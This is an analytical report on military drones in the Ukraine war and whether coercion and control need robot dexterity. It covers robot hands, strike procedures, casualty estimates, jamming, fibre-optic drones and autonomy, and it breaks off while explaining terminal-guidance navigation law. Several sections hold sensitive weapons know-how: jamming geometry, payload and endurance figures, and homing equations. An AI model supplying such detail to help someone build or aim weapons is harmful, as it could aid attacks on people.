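# Military drones and whether coercive power needs dexterity

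## Dexterity, unmanned systems and the uses of force

Military drones are aircraft, ground vehicles and boats that scout, carry supplies or attack with no person aboard. Armed forces used them mostly for reconnaissance until 2001, when the United States began firing missiles from them over Afghanistan. They became a mass weapon in the war that Russia launched against Ukraine in 2022. None of these machines can tie a knot or change its own battery, yet small explosive-carrying aircraft now cause most of the casualties on the Ukrainian front, more than artillery, which did much of the killing in the large land wars of the last century.

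Soldiers dig, load, carry, bandage and unjam weapons, so one might have expected machines to need good hands before they could do much of a soldier's work. Some people who worry about AI do treat hands as central. A research note by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving argues that the need for human hands holds back today's AI systems, however capable they are. It also allows that machines far short of a robot army could be catastrophic, such as a system able to attack chosen world leaders. Both claims can be true if some kinds of physical power need hands and others do not. To tell these kinds apart, we need to define terms, first for what bodies can do and then for what force is for.

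### Dexterity and its neighbours

Dexterity, or fine manipulation, is the skilled handling of objects by contact, such as plugging in a connector, soldering a wire or replacing a burnt-out motor. People often use the word loosely for physical ability in general, but this report needs the narrower meaning because drones have considerable physical ability of other kinds. They have flight control, which keeps an aircraft stable and on course. Many have some perception, the ability to work out what is where from a camera or other sensor. Ground vehicles have locomotion, the ability to move themselves over terrain.

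A machine can have some of these abilities without the others. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when "self-sufficient AI" might arrive. Cotra uses the term for AI systems and machines that could maintain and multiply themselves with no human work. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, cites Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch along the pavement at four miles an hour, as an example of robots that work. They can see and move, but somebody else has to put the lunch in. A person can tie a shoelace in the dark, which takes dexterity but not sight. Lee also points out that dancing, which is hard for people, is rather easy for robots, while picking something up without crushing it is not. A video of a humanoid robot turning a somersault is therefore evidence of how well it moves around, but almost none of how well it can use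 its fingers.

Roboticists met this difficulty early, and its best-known statement is Moravec's paradox. Hans Moravec (1988) wrote in *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers perform at adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard, perhaps impossible, to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalled that in the early 1970s, laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to computers whose reasoning programs already did about as well as college freshmen. The best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. Twenty years later, Carnegie Mellon University had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a robot to find and move ordinary chess pieces would still have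 been complex and unreliable.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have evolved for those tasks. Abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old, and humans are not very good at it in absolute terms. He expected faster computers to close the gap, and tentatively predicted that a first generation of robots able to manipulate most objects and do light mechanical assembly would appear between 2000 and 2010. Computers did become faster, but robots with those abilities did not appear as he had predicted.

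The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that the paradox deserves little weight because nobody has ever tested it. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers find neither kind interesting, and leaving them out makes it seem that what is hard for people is easy for machines and the reverse. Narayanan also offers computer vision as a counterexample. It was a standard illustration of the paradox until around 2012, when deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) sharply improved object recognition. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, likewise says that software matched people at outlining the cats in a photograph during the 2010s.

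This is a good objection to the paradox as a general law. Moravec's 1988 wording listed perception and mobility but did not mention hands. A drone needs both of the abilities he listed, and machines have become much better at them. Machines have improved more slowly at handling objects, for reasons that do not depend on any theory about the evolution of the brain.

### Why machines fly better than they handle

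A quadcopter, the four-rotor aircraft on which most small military drones are modelled, is very nearly a rigid body, so twelve numbers describe its motion, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of turning. The flight software controls only the speeds of the four motors. Each rotor's lift grows roughly with the square of its speed. Speeding up all four makes the aircraft climb, while speeding up the rear pair and slowing the front pair tips it forward, so that part of the lift pulls it along. If it tips by an angle θ while holding its height, it accelerates at g tan θ (ignoring drag), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A tilt of 30 degrees gives about 5.7 metres per second squared. A gyroscope on a cheap chip measures the turning directly, and the software compares the measurement with what the pilot asked for and corrects the motors hundreds of times a second.

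Flying in open air also leaves room for error. A drone that drifts half a metre off course above a field loses nothing and needs only a small correction, and air behaves much the same over one field as over the next. Wind, trees and radio jamming make a drone harder to operate, but they do not change the basic control problem.

A hand has more than twenty independent joint movements, but controlling its grip force is harder than coordinating them. If two fingertips hold a 200-gram part by friction, each must press with a force of at least mg/2μ, where m is the part's mass, g is gravitational acceleration and μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and part. If μ is 0.5, each finger needs to press with about 2 newtons. If oil on the part lowers μ to 0.1, each needs nearly 10 newtons, which may be enough to crack the casing. A camera measures neither the friction nor the force, so the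 robot has to determine them by touch before the part drops or breaks.

Contact is also abrupt. A fingertip just short of a surface exerts no force on it, and a moment later it may exert a lot. Each fingertip can be clear of the object, stuck to it or sliding across it, and different equations govern each case. Five fingertips have 3⁵, or 243, combinations of these states, and an ordinary action like turning a screw passes through many of them. The objects add to the difficulty, because a cable bends differently each time someone picks it up and a plug half a millimetre out of line does not go in.

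Lee says that aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but that nobody is close to building a machine with a bird's energy efficiency and its ability to land on a branch. Landing on a branch means moving from free flight into contact. An attack drone mostly avoids this problem because it touches its target only once and doesn't need to do so gently. Coefficient Giving's list of open questions includes whether progress in military drones will spill over into humanoid robots. I expect better vision to carry over, since both kinds of machine need it, but more practice at flying should do little to improve a robot's use of its fingers.

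### Robot hands in late 2026

Most working robots have no jointed fingers. Rodney Brooks (2025), in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, observes that the dominant robot hand is still the parallel-jaw gripper, two flat fingers that open and close, which dates from the mid-1960s. Suction cups are the second most common. Laboratories have built many hands with jointed fingers, but he says none has been strong and durable enough for industry.

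In recent tests, software has had mixed but mostly poor results on manipulation tasks. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) tested how well general-purpose AI models could control a robot on LIBERO-10, a standard set of manipulation tasks, without being trained for it. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, succeeded 44 per cent of the time and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 43 per cent. The models did fairly well at placing objects but badly at precise arrangements and long sequences of steps. Software trained specially for such tasks may do better.

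*HandsOn* (2026), a simulated benchmark made for dexterous hands, produced much lower scores. It ran 66 tasks ten times each, with a multimodal model (one that takes in images as well as text) as the planner. Of the 660 trials, 29 succeeded, a little over 4 per cent. Only ten of the fifty core tasks had any successes. The best result, seven out of ten, was on rotating a propeller, a much simpler task than replacing the motor underneath it. The harness, the software that connects the model to the simulated robot, may have caused some of the failures, but *HandsOn* does not establish how many.

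*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes the hand event at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, where the tasks included picking up beans with tweezers, weighing out 20 grams of powder to within half a gram, and connecting cables. The organisers gave autonomous runs twice the weight of remotely controlled ones, but qualifying was still much harder for autonomous entries.

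That result bears on a dispute between Cotra and Lee. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are not yet useful mainly because their "brains" are poor. Lee thinks that their bodies also fall short, especially the hands, and wear out too soon. If a person can do work with a robot hand that software cannot, the hand is not the only obstacle, which gives Cotra's view some support. But the hand may still not be good enough, because a person steering a robot has a lifetime of experience handling things and may be making up for a bad hand.

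Brooks's own argument is about touch. He has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the PackBot, a military ground robot, and he thinks humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech and images because engineers already knew how to capture the signals that matter. Telephone engineers knew which parts of a voice a listener needs, and cameras preserved what an eye needs. No comparable technology exists to record, store and play back touch, so companies that train robots on videos of people's hands leave out much of what the hands are doing.

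Brooks cites a count of about 17,000 touch receptors of one broad class in the hairless skin of a human hand, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. He also describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised. She fumbles, fails to pick up a dropped match, goes back to the box, and takes about four times as long.

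But she does light the match. The film shows that touch makes handling quick and sure, but not that handling is impossible without touch at the fingertips (she could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles). A robot that took half a minute over each match might be useless in some factories but acceptable in others. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, mentions another reply, that self-driving cars use radar and lidar (which measures distance by laser) to make up for cameras inferior to the eye, and that robot hands might likewise combine several cruder sensors. Brooks himself points to an MIT experiment in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached. The robot's touch sensors record what happens while the wearer feels some of the force at the joints.

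Brooks explains persuasively why video alone is a poor way to teach robots dexterity. He is less persuasive in predicting that humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years from profitable use, and he has a stake in the matter, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots. Coefficient Giving, citing the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the largest manipulation models are trained with roughly 1 per cent of the computing power used for leading models in other fields, and that the scarce input seems to be data. That shortage could ease quickly if someone found a good way to collect the data. Narayanan calls it "false comfort" to assume that robotics must improve slowly because it has been hard so far, and the history of computer vision supports him. As of late 2026, though, reliable general-purpose robot hands do not exist.

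### The kinds of unmanned system

An unmanned system is a vehicle with no person aboard, steered remotely or by software. The most common weapon among them is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small and usually expendable aircraft that a pilot flies through its onboard camera. Reconnaissance drones stay up longer and look for targets. Heavier multi-rotor aircraft drop bombs or deliver supplies, then return for reuse. A one-way attack drone, such as the Iranian-designed Shahed, flies much further, often hundreds of kilometres, and destroys itself when it hits its target. Larger reusable aircraft, such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, launch missiles or guided bombs from a distance.

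Ground robots (unmanned ground vehicles, or UGVs) carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, lay mines and sometimes attack. Sea drones (unmanned surface vehicles, or USVs) ram explosives into ships or keep watch. Among military unmanned systems, the closest equivalent to a hand is the gripper arm on a bomb-disposal robot, which a person normally operates from a safe distance.

Autonomy is separate from dexterity. It is the share of finding, choosing and attacking a target that software does without a person. An FPV drone that steers itself into a truck is more autonomous than one flown by a pilot, but no more dexterous.

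### Brute force, coercion and control

What such machines can accomplish depends on what their owner wants. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion. Brute force takes or destroys something directly, whatever the opponent decides. Coercion changes what someone does by threatening harm that they can avoid by complying. A threat works best when its maker never has to carry it out, because harm already done gives the victim no reason to comply, except as a warning of more to come.

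Control is lasting command of a place and its people, including the power to search, detain and administer. An army may win it by brute force and keep it partly by coercion, but much of it is daily work that neither term describes.

A hypothetical village of four hundred people lies beside a river, with a bridge, a grain store and a few soldiers billeted in the school. An enemy commander has plenty of drones but nobody on the ground.

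An attacker who wants to destroy a bridge or kill soldiers needs machines that can find the target, reach it and deliver enough explosive. Success doesn't depend on what nearby villagers think, and the machines don't need dexterity at the moment of attack. Brute force can also be used to take things, which is harder than destroying them. Drones can burn a village's grain where it lies, but to carry it off someone must open the doors, fill the sacks and load them.

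Suppose the commander instead warns the villagers that drones will burn one house each night unless they bring the grain to the crossroads by Friday. If the threat works, the villagers do the physical work that drones without hands cannot. For that to happen, they have to understand the demand and believe the threat. They must also believe that the houses will stand if they comply, because people who expect to lose their homes either way have no reason to hand over the grain. The commander therefore needs drones that can hold back as reliably as they strike, and some way to tell whether the villagers have obeyed. Checking is easy in this case because a heap of sacks at a crossroads is visible from the air. It would be harder if he had demanded that nobody shelter a deserter, since he would have to know what was going on in the cellars.

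If the commander wants control of the village, somebody has to go into the cellars, open cupboards, read papers, separate the deserter from his cousin and take him away alive. The next morning, somebody has to mend the water pump and settle who gets the grain. A drone overhead can kill the deserter if he steps outside, and enough drones can keep everyone indoors or drive them out altogether, but emptying the village does not amount to governing it. Here too, the commander might try threatening the local policeman and the clerk until they run the village for him. He would then depend on both of them to keep obeying and to tell him the truth about what they found indoors.

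## How a drone strike works and which steps need hands

Drones have their clearest record in destruction, which also seems to be the task where they need hands least. The FPV drone is the best test of this because it is the most common weapon and its crews have described how they use it. Jajcay, a former Slovak army officer, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas and kept statistics on its flights. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes a finicky weapon that failed more often than it hit, and much of the trouble arose before takeoff.

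### One sortie, step by step

The drone usually measures 18 to 30 centimetres along each side and carries an explosive charge of up to 1.5 kilograms. The pilot watches the camera feed through video goggles. A navigator, who can usually see both this feed and the view from reconnaissance drones, tells the pilot where to go. RSI Europe, a drone company, calls the navigator the central figure of the team and says the pilot need not be the team's most experienced tactician.

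| Step | Kind of work | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Unpack the drone and test its radio, camera and software | Handling, some sensing | Crew |
| Fit the battery and the charge, and arm it | Handling | Crew |
| Carry the drone to the launch spot | Handling | Crew |
| Accept or refuse the target, and wait for a free radio frequency | Deciding | Crew and commanders |
| Take off and cross to the target area | Flying | Pilot, helped by flight software |
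| Find the target and identify it | Sensing | Pilot, navigator and reconnaissance crew |
| Go ahead or break off | Deciding | Navigator and pilot |
| Dive into the target | Flying | Pilot, or terminal guidance on some models |
| Film the result | Sensing | Reconnaissance crew |

All the physical handling happens before take-off. After that the crew watches, decides and steers, and only the pilot uses their hands, to work a controller. Even steering doesn't require hands, because the drone receives a radio signal that software can also produce.

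About a quarter of the drones that reached Jajcay's team had a fault that kept them from taking off, most often in the radio receiver or the video transmitter. The crew usually found the fault only while preparing the drone to fly. A software update sometimes fixed it. Otherwise the crew might strip the drone for spare parts, which is the kind of work that robot hands in 2026 mostly fail at.

Some larger drones need more of this work. The Bulava is a Ukrainian loitering munition, a one-way weapon that can circle while its crew looks for a target. Its operators told the Kyiv Post, in *‘Belgorod? Easily’*, that they assemble it by hand and balance every component, because any change affects its accuracy. According to guidance for American scout crews on DVIDS, the US military's media service, managing and replacing batteries and rearming the aircraft are often the leading causes of disruption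 at launch.

An FPV drone goes through all this only once. It never comes back, so nobody has to land, recharge or repair it. Crews have to handle a reusable bomber again after each flight. Ptak (2026), a correspondent for the *Washington Times*, filmed a crew in a basement loading a heavy quadcopter called Perun for another run. CEPA's *Dragon Drones*, an article from a Washington policy institute, describes a team hurriedly rearming its drone so that the pilot can attack soldiers he has just driven from their dugout.

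The explosive removes the need for manual work at the target. Someone disabling a truck with tools must open the bonnet, find the right part and work it loose, whereas a charge only has to reach the truck. Nearly all the energy of the strike is stored in the charge before take-off. If all 1.5 kilograms were TNT, it would release about 6 million joules, roughly the kinetic energy of a ten-tonne lorry at 125 kilometres an hour. A 3-kilogram drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour adds only a little over a thousand joules.

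The charge can also land slightly off target and still work, but the margin is small. Perun's bomb landed metres from its target in a strong wind, and Ptak counts that as a miss. Flying an FPV drone through a doorway or the open hatch of a vehicle takes great precision, but only in steering, and Jajcay says the videos of such strikes show rare exceptions.

A mortar crew also does its handling before the shot, and does it faster. Jajcay estimates that good mortar crews can put rounds on a target in under five minutes, while his own FPV team took about fifteen from request to impact in ideal conditions. But a mortar crew cannot change a bomb's course after firing it, while an FPV crew can keep watching and change its mind until the last seconds, and can follow a man who runs.

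### What share of casualties drones cause

Estimates of the share of losses caused by drones vary a good deal. In January 2026, *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), from the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, attributed 60 per cent of the Russian army's losses to FPV drones. The same month, *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the Constitution Protection Bureau, one of Latvia's intelligence services, attributed 70 to 80 per cent of the killed and wounded in both armies to drones of various types. By the summer, Euromaidan Press' *Russia now loses more soldiers than it recruits* had put the FPV share of Russian casualties at up to 90 per cent.

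The Ukrainian and Latvian figures can both be right because they measure different things. The council counted only FPV drones, while the bureau counted all types, including bombers, so one would expect the bureau's figure to be higher. The bureau also counted dead and wounded soldiers on both sides, whereas the council referred to Russian "losses", which it did not define and which can include vehicles and guns as well as soldiers.

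The 90 per cent figure is weaker, because Euromaidan Press gives no source for it and "up to" makes it a maximum, not an average. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drones Hit Over 800,000 Russian Military Targets* (2026), Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wrote that June that drones accounted for more than 90 per cent of enemy targets hit. That is a different measure, since his targets included depots, vehicles, jammers and other drones. It is unclear whether one figure came from the other.

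Ukrainian sources also disagree with each other. *Syrsky* (2026), a Kyiv Post article, reports that most Ukrainian army estimates attributed between a quarter and a half of Russian casualties and equipment losses to drone strikes, but about 90 per cent in some recent actions. It also reports that drones struck 33,019 Russian soldiers in December 2025. That is 94 per cent of the month's official total of 35,050 casualties from all causes.

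Ukraine's way of confirming hits probably favours drones. Its forces want video of the FPV drone closing on its target, then pictures of the damage from a reconnaissance drone. A shell carries no camera, so if it kills a man no drone is watching, the death may go unrecorded. Ukrainian units also earn points for confirmed strikes, which they exchange for drones and other equipment, so they have a reason to claim casualties that several weapons helped to cause. Such cases must be common, since most of Jajcay's sorties were against targets that a mortar or a dropped munition had already struck. In December 2025, near Dobropillia, 24 Russian vehicles drove into minefields laid by drones and then came under fire from mortars, artillery, rockets, FPV drones and bombers, so nobody can cleanly divide the deaths between weapons.

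The best outside check comes from Russian military doctors, who had no reason to exaggerate the effect of Ukrainian drones. They interviewed about 6,000 wounded soldiers and published the results in a Russian Defence Ministry journal in March 2025. According to IStories' *Three Quarters of Russian Military Injuries in Positional Warfare Are From UAVs* (2025), drones had injured more than 75 per cent of them, artillery another 20 per cent and small arms 4 per cent. This fits the Latvian range well. But the doctors looked only at periods when neither side was on the offensive, and their sample excluded soldiers who died. In an earlier study of wounds from assaults, they attributed 94.4 per cent to shrapnel and blast, without separating drones from shells.

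Evidence from the Ukrainian wounded is thinner. Kostiantyn Humeniuk, the Ukrainian forces' chief surgeon, said in October 2025 that shrapnel caused 81.3 per cent of wounds and bullets 18.7 per cent (Batiuk 2025, *Chief surgeon of Ukrainian Armed Forces*). Shells, mortars and mines also produce shrapnel, so the drones' share of wounds is probably well below 81 per cent. Humeniuk has nonetheless called FPV drones the main cause of casualties among Ukrainian troops, according to Ukrinform's *Fewer wounded soldiers returning to duty due to FPV drone injuries*. *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction*, from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, relays a claim that 70 per cent of injuries at one medical facility near Pokrovsk came from FPV attacks along the roads. That facility treated civilians as well as soldiers, and busy roads under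 drone attack are not typical of the whole front. *Pattern of blast injuries*, a systematic review, found only a few studies from current wars, with little detail on the explosions, so the medical literature cannot yet settle what share of wounds drones cause.

The share of civilian casualties attributed to drones depends on which drones are counted. The Conflict Intelligence Team, an independent group, recorded at least 2,919 civilians killed and 17,775 wounded by Russian forces in 2025, according to UNN's *2025 became the deadliest year for Ukrainians* (2026). Drone strikes killed at least 1,376 of them and wounded 10,089, or 55 per cent of all these casualties. UN monitors who counted short-range drones separately attributed just over a quarter of confirmed civilian casualties to them, according to Frontliner's *The drone sees its target*.

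Independent evidence supports the Latvian range for soldiers, at least among Russians wounded in static fighting. No independent source has confirmed 90 per cent as an average. Even the lower figures are a huge change from 2022. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026) reports that artillery caused more than 70 per cent of Ukrainian losses that year.

### How many drones it takes

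The June 2026 figures from Euromaidan Press allow a rough estimate of the effort behind each casualty. Russia launched about 301,000 FPV drones that month. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, claimed a 1.5-to-1 advantage in them, which the outlet takes to mean that Ukraine launched half as many again:

301,000 × 1.5 ≈ 451,500

Russia suffered about 39,300 casualties in the same month, so for each one Ukraine launched

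451,500 ÷ 39,300 ≈ 11.5 FPV drones.

Guns, mines or bombers killed or wounded some of those soldiers. Ukraine launched about 13 FPV drones for each person they killed or wounded if they caused 90 per cent of the casualties, and about 19 if they caused 60 per cent. Jajcay put the material cost of a sortie at about $500. At that price, the drones and explosives cost between $6,400 and $9,600 per FPV casualty.

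The December figures give a similar result. Ukraine's drone forces flew more than 339,000 missions that month and struck 33,019 soldiers, or about one for every ten flights. The similarity is partly coincidence, because the December total includes bombers, which land and fly again. All the numbers in both calculations come from the Ukrainian side, and the number of Ukrainian launches in June is inferred from a general's ratio.

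Some of the ten drones in eleven that cause no casualties still do damage. Fedorov said that in May 2026 Ukrainian forces struck more than 181,000 verified targets and killed or seriously wounded 31,530 soldiers, which is nearly six targets for every soldier. A drone that burns a supply truck or knocks out a jammer counts as a launch without a casualty, but it may harm the Russian army more than one that wounds a rifleman.

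Some launches have no particular target. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI, describes how the more capable Ukrainian units keep FPV drones over a position shortly before they attack it. This stops the defenders from moving, so the attackers still know where they are. The ratio also doesn't count harm from delayed treatment. The Russian doctors found that wounded men took 14.5 hours to reach surgery, three times as long as before, because drones made it dangerous to fetch them.

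This calculation understates how many drones each casualty requires, because it counts only those that were launched. If a quarter of Ukraine's drones still had faults in June 2026, as in Jajcay's unit a year or so earlier, the army needed to receive about 15 for each Russian casualty, and its crews had to unpack and test every one.

### Weight, range and weather

A charge of 1.5 kilograms can kill people and wreck a car, but it is small for a battlefield. Watling reports that suitably modified armoured vehicles can survive 10 to 15 FPV hits with damage that crews can repair. Drones also rarely carry enough explosive to destroy well-protected targets, such as a jammer or a pilot's deep dugout. Ukraine has some drones with far heavier charges, such as the FP-2, which carries a 107-kilogram warhead, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against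 Russia* (2026). But Watling notes that a bigger drone costs more and is more likely to be intercepted.

Extra weight also drains the battery faster than one might expect. The least power with which a rotor aircraft can hover is

P = √((mg)³ / 2ρA)

where m is its total mass, g is gravitational acceleration, ρ is the density of the air and A is the area that the rotors sweep. Power therefore rises with mass to the power of one and a half. A drone that doubles its weight by taking on a charge needs about 2.8 times the power to hover on the same rotors, so its battery lasts about a third as long. In forward flight the numbers differ, but weight still costs endurance. Batteries on Jajcay's drones often died in the air. Even the Lancet, a more expensive Russian loitering munition with wings, flies for only about 40 minutes, as Kaushal and Cranny-Evans report, while the reconnaissance drone that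 finds its targets can stay up for four hours.

Jajcay's pilots sat up to 10 kilometres from their targets. By early 2026, Ukrainian FPV drones and bombers could reach about 20 kilometres, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's war is getting cheaper* (2026). But Watling found from Ukrainian army statistics for 2025 that most FPV kills fell within 3 kilometres of the forward Ukrainian positions, on either side. Pilots lose reach when the enemy forces them back, since a drone with a 15-kilometre range covers only 5 kilometres of enemy ground if it starts 10 kilometres behind the line.

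Wind, rain, snow and fog ground FPV drones. In a Ukrainian winter it is dark for 14 hours a day, and in Jajcay's time few of the drones had night vision, which doubled the price. Both armies plan around these gaps. Russian units wait for bad weather to rush men forward on motorcycles and buggies. Ukrainian assault troops like to start when the ground and the things on it are close to the same temperature, because that is when troops stand out least on a thermal camera. Howitzers and mortars work in fog and under jamming, which is one reason neither army has given them up. Early in 2026, Euromaidan Press still credited artillery with about 40 per cent of Ukraine's frontline firepower.

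### Jamming and the fibre-optic answer

Jajcay found that the radio link was the biggest weakness. Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent of his team's sorties. A further 3 per cent failed because Ukrainian jammers came on without warning, and at least another 3 per cent because of interference from other drones. Only 43 per cent of sorties ended with the drone hitting its intended target and exploding properly.

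A jammer has an advantage when it is closer to the drone than the pilot is, because the strength of a radio signal in open air falls with the square of distance. If a drone is 8 kilometres from its pilot and 200 metres from a jammer with a transmitter of the same power, the jammer is 40 times closer, so its noise reaches the drone 40², or 1,600, times as strongly as the pilot's commands. The pilot is more likely to lose control as the drone nears its target, because soldiers and vehicles often carry their own jammers. Hills and buildings also block the signal, so a drone close to the ground may lose contact with its pilot even if nobody is jamming it.

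As many as a dozen teams might also share a handful of radio frequencies, so a crew sometimes waited half an hour for one to come free. When the Ukrainian side switched on its own jammers, Jajcay's drones could stay on the ground for hours.

A fibre-optic drone replaces the radio link with a thin glass cable that it unwinds as it flies. The video and the pilot's commands travel along the cable as light, so jammers cannot interfere with them, hills do not block them, and crews do not have to wait for a free frequency. The battery also lasts longer without a radio transmitter, so the drone can land beside a road and wait several hours for a vehicle to pass.

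The cable can snag on an obstacle, and the drone cannot circle or double back without tangling it. Jajcay never flew a fibre-optic drone, but several pilots told him they avoided them. He wrote in 2025 that 10 kilometres of cable roughly doubled the cost of a drone. The Kyiv Independent reported in 2026 that the price of a 50-kilometre spool had risen from around $300 to around $2,500, while a radio-controlled FPV drone could cost as little as $350. Both armies import most of their cable from China, but Russia relies on fibre far more and has suffered more from the price rise.

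A fibre-optic link avoids radio jamming, but somebody still has to prepare the drone and its spool by hand before each launch. Terminal guidance also counters jamming, because software can finish an attack after the link is lost, but it can only steer at what it recognises.

### Nets, interceptors and the hunt for crews

Cruder defences also work. Watling writes that forces can easily protect their positions from FPV drones, and that the drones are comparatively easy to shoot down. Ukrainian gunners dig their howitzers into tree lines behind mesh screens, which they open only to fire, and they rarely fire more than ten rounds at a time. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans describe similar precautions against the Lancet, including several layers of netting and separate hides for storing and firing a gun. A gun under a net survives, but it fires less often and moves less freely, so the drones limit its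 use somewhat even without hitting it.

Interceptors, drones that attack other drones, have done best against larger aircraft. On 13 and 14 May 2026, Russia sent 1,567 attack drones at Ukraine. The Ukrainian air force claimed to have shot down or otherwise stopped 94 per cent, and an adviser to the defence minister credited interceptors with about 30 per cent. The Kyiv Independent reports that one interceptor, the Sting, costs about $2,300, while a Shahed-type drone costs at least $35,000. But a Sting costs more than six times as much as a $350 FPV drone. It makes more sense to use interceptors against the reconnaissance drones that find targets for the FPV crews, and Ukraine has brought down thousands of those.

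Both armies also attack drone crews on the ground. Rubicon, a Russian drone unit set up to develop new tactics, searches for the radio emissions of powerful drone antennas and attacks the teams that use them. It destroyed 70 per cent of the drone units in one Ukrainian brigade, according to a report that Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite. Watling notes that an enemy can also find and strike the pilots of fibre-optic drones. The Bulava crew told the Kyiv Post that Russian forces often traced drones back to their launch sites. Its members therefore stayed underground most of the time and launched as quickly as they could when they came out.

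## How much of the flying and targeting software now does

Drone crews are scarce, the enemy hunts them, and the radio links they depend on often fail. Both armies in Ukraine therefore want software to take over more of the crew's work. Software already flies parts of an attack well, but people still choose most of the targets.

An unmanned system is not necessarily autonomous. When Ukrainian forces attacked near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024 with ground robots and FPV drones but no infantry, people steered the machines remotely. Kateryna Bondar describes the attack in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, her 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. She notes that Ukraine has no legal definition of autonomy and that Ukrainians often call a weapon autonomous when they mean only that it is unmanned or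 has a few automatic functions.

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who led the Pentagon team behind the first American policy on autonomous weapons, defines autonomy as a machine's ability to do a particular task with no human input. In War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, he declines to draw up another chart of "levels". Real drones can be hard to rank by level because they automate different parts of the flight. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, flies parts of its route by itself, but a person mostly steers the final approach. With many FPV drones, a pilot flies to the target and software finishes the attack.

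A cruder scale classifies weapons only by the role people play in each attack. People are "in the loop" if the weapon waits for their approval before each attack, "on the loop" if it acts by itself but they can stop it, and "out of the loop" if they can neither approve nor stop the attack. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 instead classifies weapons by who chooses the target. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

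### Who does each part of an attack

An attack has five parts. The last column of the table describes the V2U, a Russian drone that may be the first in this war to do all five by itself.

| Part of the attack | Ordinary FPV drone | FPV drone with terminal guidance | V2U, on the evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Pilot | Pilot, though software can hold a course through jamming | Software |
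| Detection | Crew | Crew, sometimes with software marking likely targets | Software |
| Target choice | Crew and commanders | Crew and commanders | Probably software |
| Decision to strike | Crew and commanders | Crew and commanders | Probably software |
| Approach | Pilot | Software | Software |

Long-range drones rely most on software to navigate. Those that Ukraine sends into Russia have to cross a belt of jammers about 60 kilometres wide, and a typical route has more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. An onboard computer works out the drone's position without GPS by comparing the camera's view of the ground with stored satellite and terrain data. But people plan the route. One Lyutyi operator told CSIS that before each mission, analysts he has never met send him a document of 15 to 20 pages with a minute-by-minute plan and details of the air defences.

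Detection software has to spot an object, identify its type and track it. Ukrainian systems used to recognise targets from about 300 metres, but by early 2025 they averaged 1 kilometre in combat and reached 2 kilometres in good conditions. CSIS reports that the software can recognise some disguises that fool the human eye, but that decoys, such as inflatable tanks, can still cause errors. Developers have to keep retraining the software as the enemy changes its methods of deception.

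Software also sifts intelligence before a drone takes off. Griselda, a Ukrainian system, transcribes intercepted Russian conversations and picks out names and places for analysts to put on a map. Its founder says it cuts the human labour involved by 99 per cent. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* points out that nobody has independently verified that figure.

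ZIR, a Ukrainian kit about the size of a bar of soap, can identify tanks, infantry, civilian cars and minivans. Recognising an object is not enough to decide whether to attack it, since a minivan might hold soldiers or a family. In Ukrainian practice, a person chooses the target and decides whether to strike.

Ukraine's Delta software combines reports from drones, satellites, microphones and civilians into a shared picture of the battlefield. In June 2026, Bondar and Matt Mande argued in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that software of this general kind would soon be able to select targets and order attacks without an operator. They want the American definition of an autonomous weapon to cover such software, even if every drone it commands is simple.

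### How terminal guidance works

A pilot using terminal guidance flies the drone to within sight of the target, marks it on the video feed and flips a switch. From then on, many times a second, the software searches a new frame for the patch of image that best matches the target, measures how far that patch is from the centre of the picture, and adjusts the motors to correct the drone's course. The camera and computer are on board, so the attack can continue after the radio link fails.

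If the target appears x pixels from the centre and the camera's focal length is f pixels, the target lies at an angle

θ = arctan(x / f)

from the direction in which the camera points. Flying straight towards that angle works against a parked truck, but a drone that always points at a moving truck ends up chasing it from behind. Guided missiles have long used a better rule. If ψ is the missile's heading, then the target's bearing is λ = ψ + θ, and the missile turns at the rate

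dψ/dt = N × dλ/dt

where N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. The missile turns until the bearing stops changing. If the bearing is steady while the target grows larger in the picture, the two are on a collision course.

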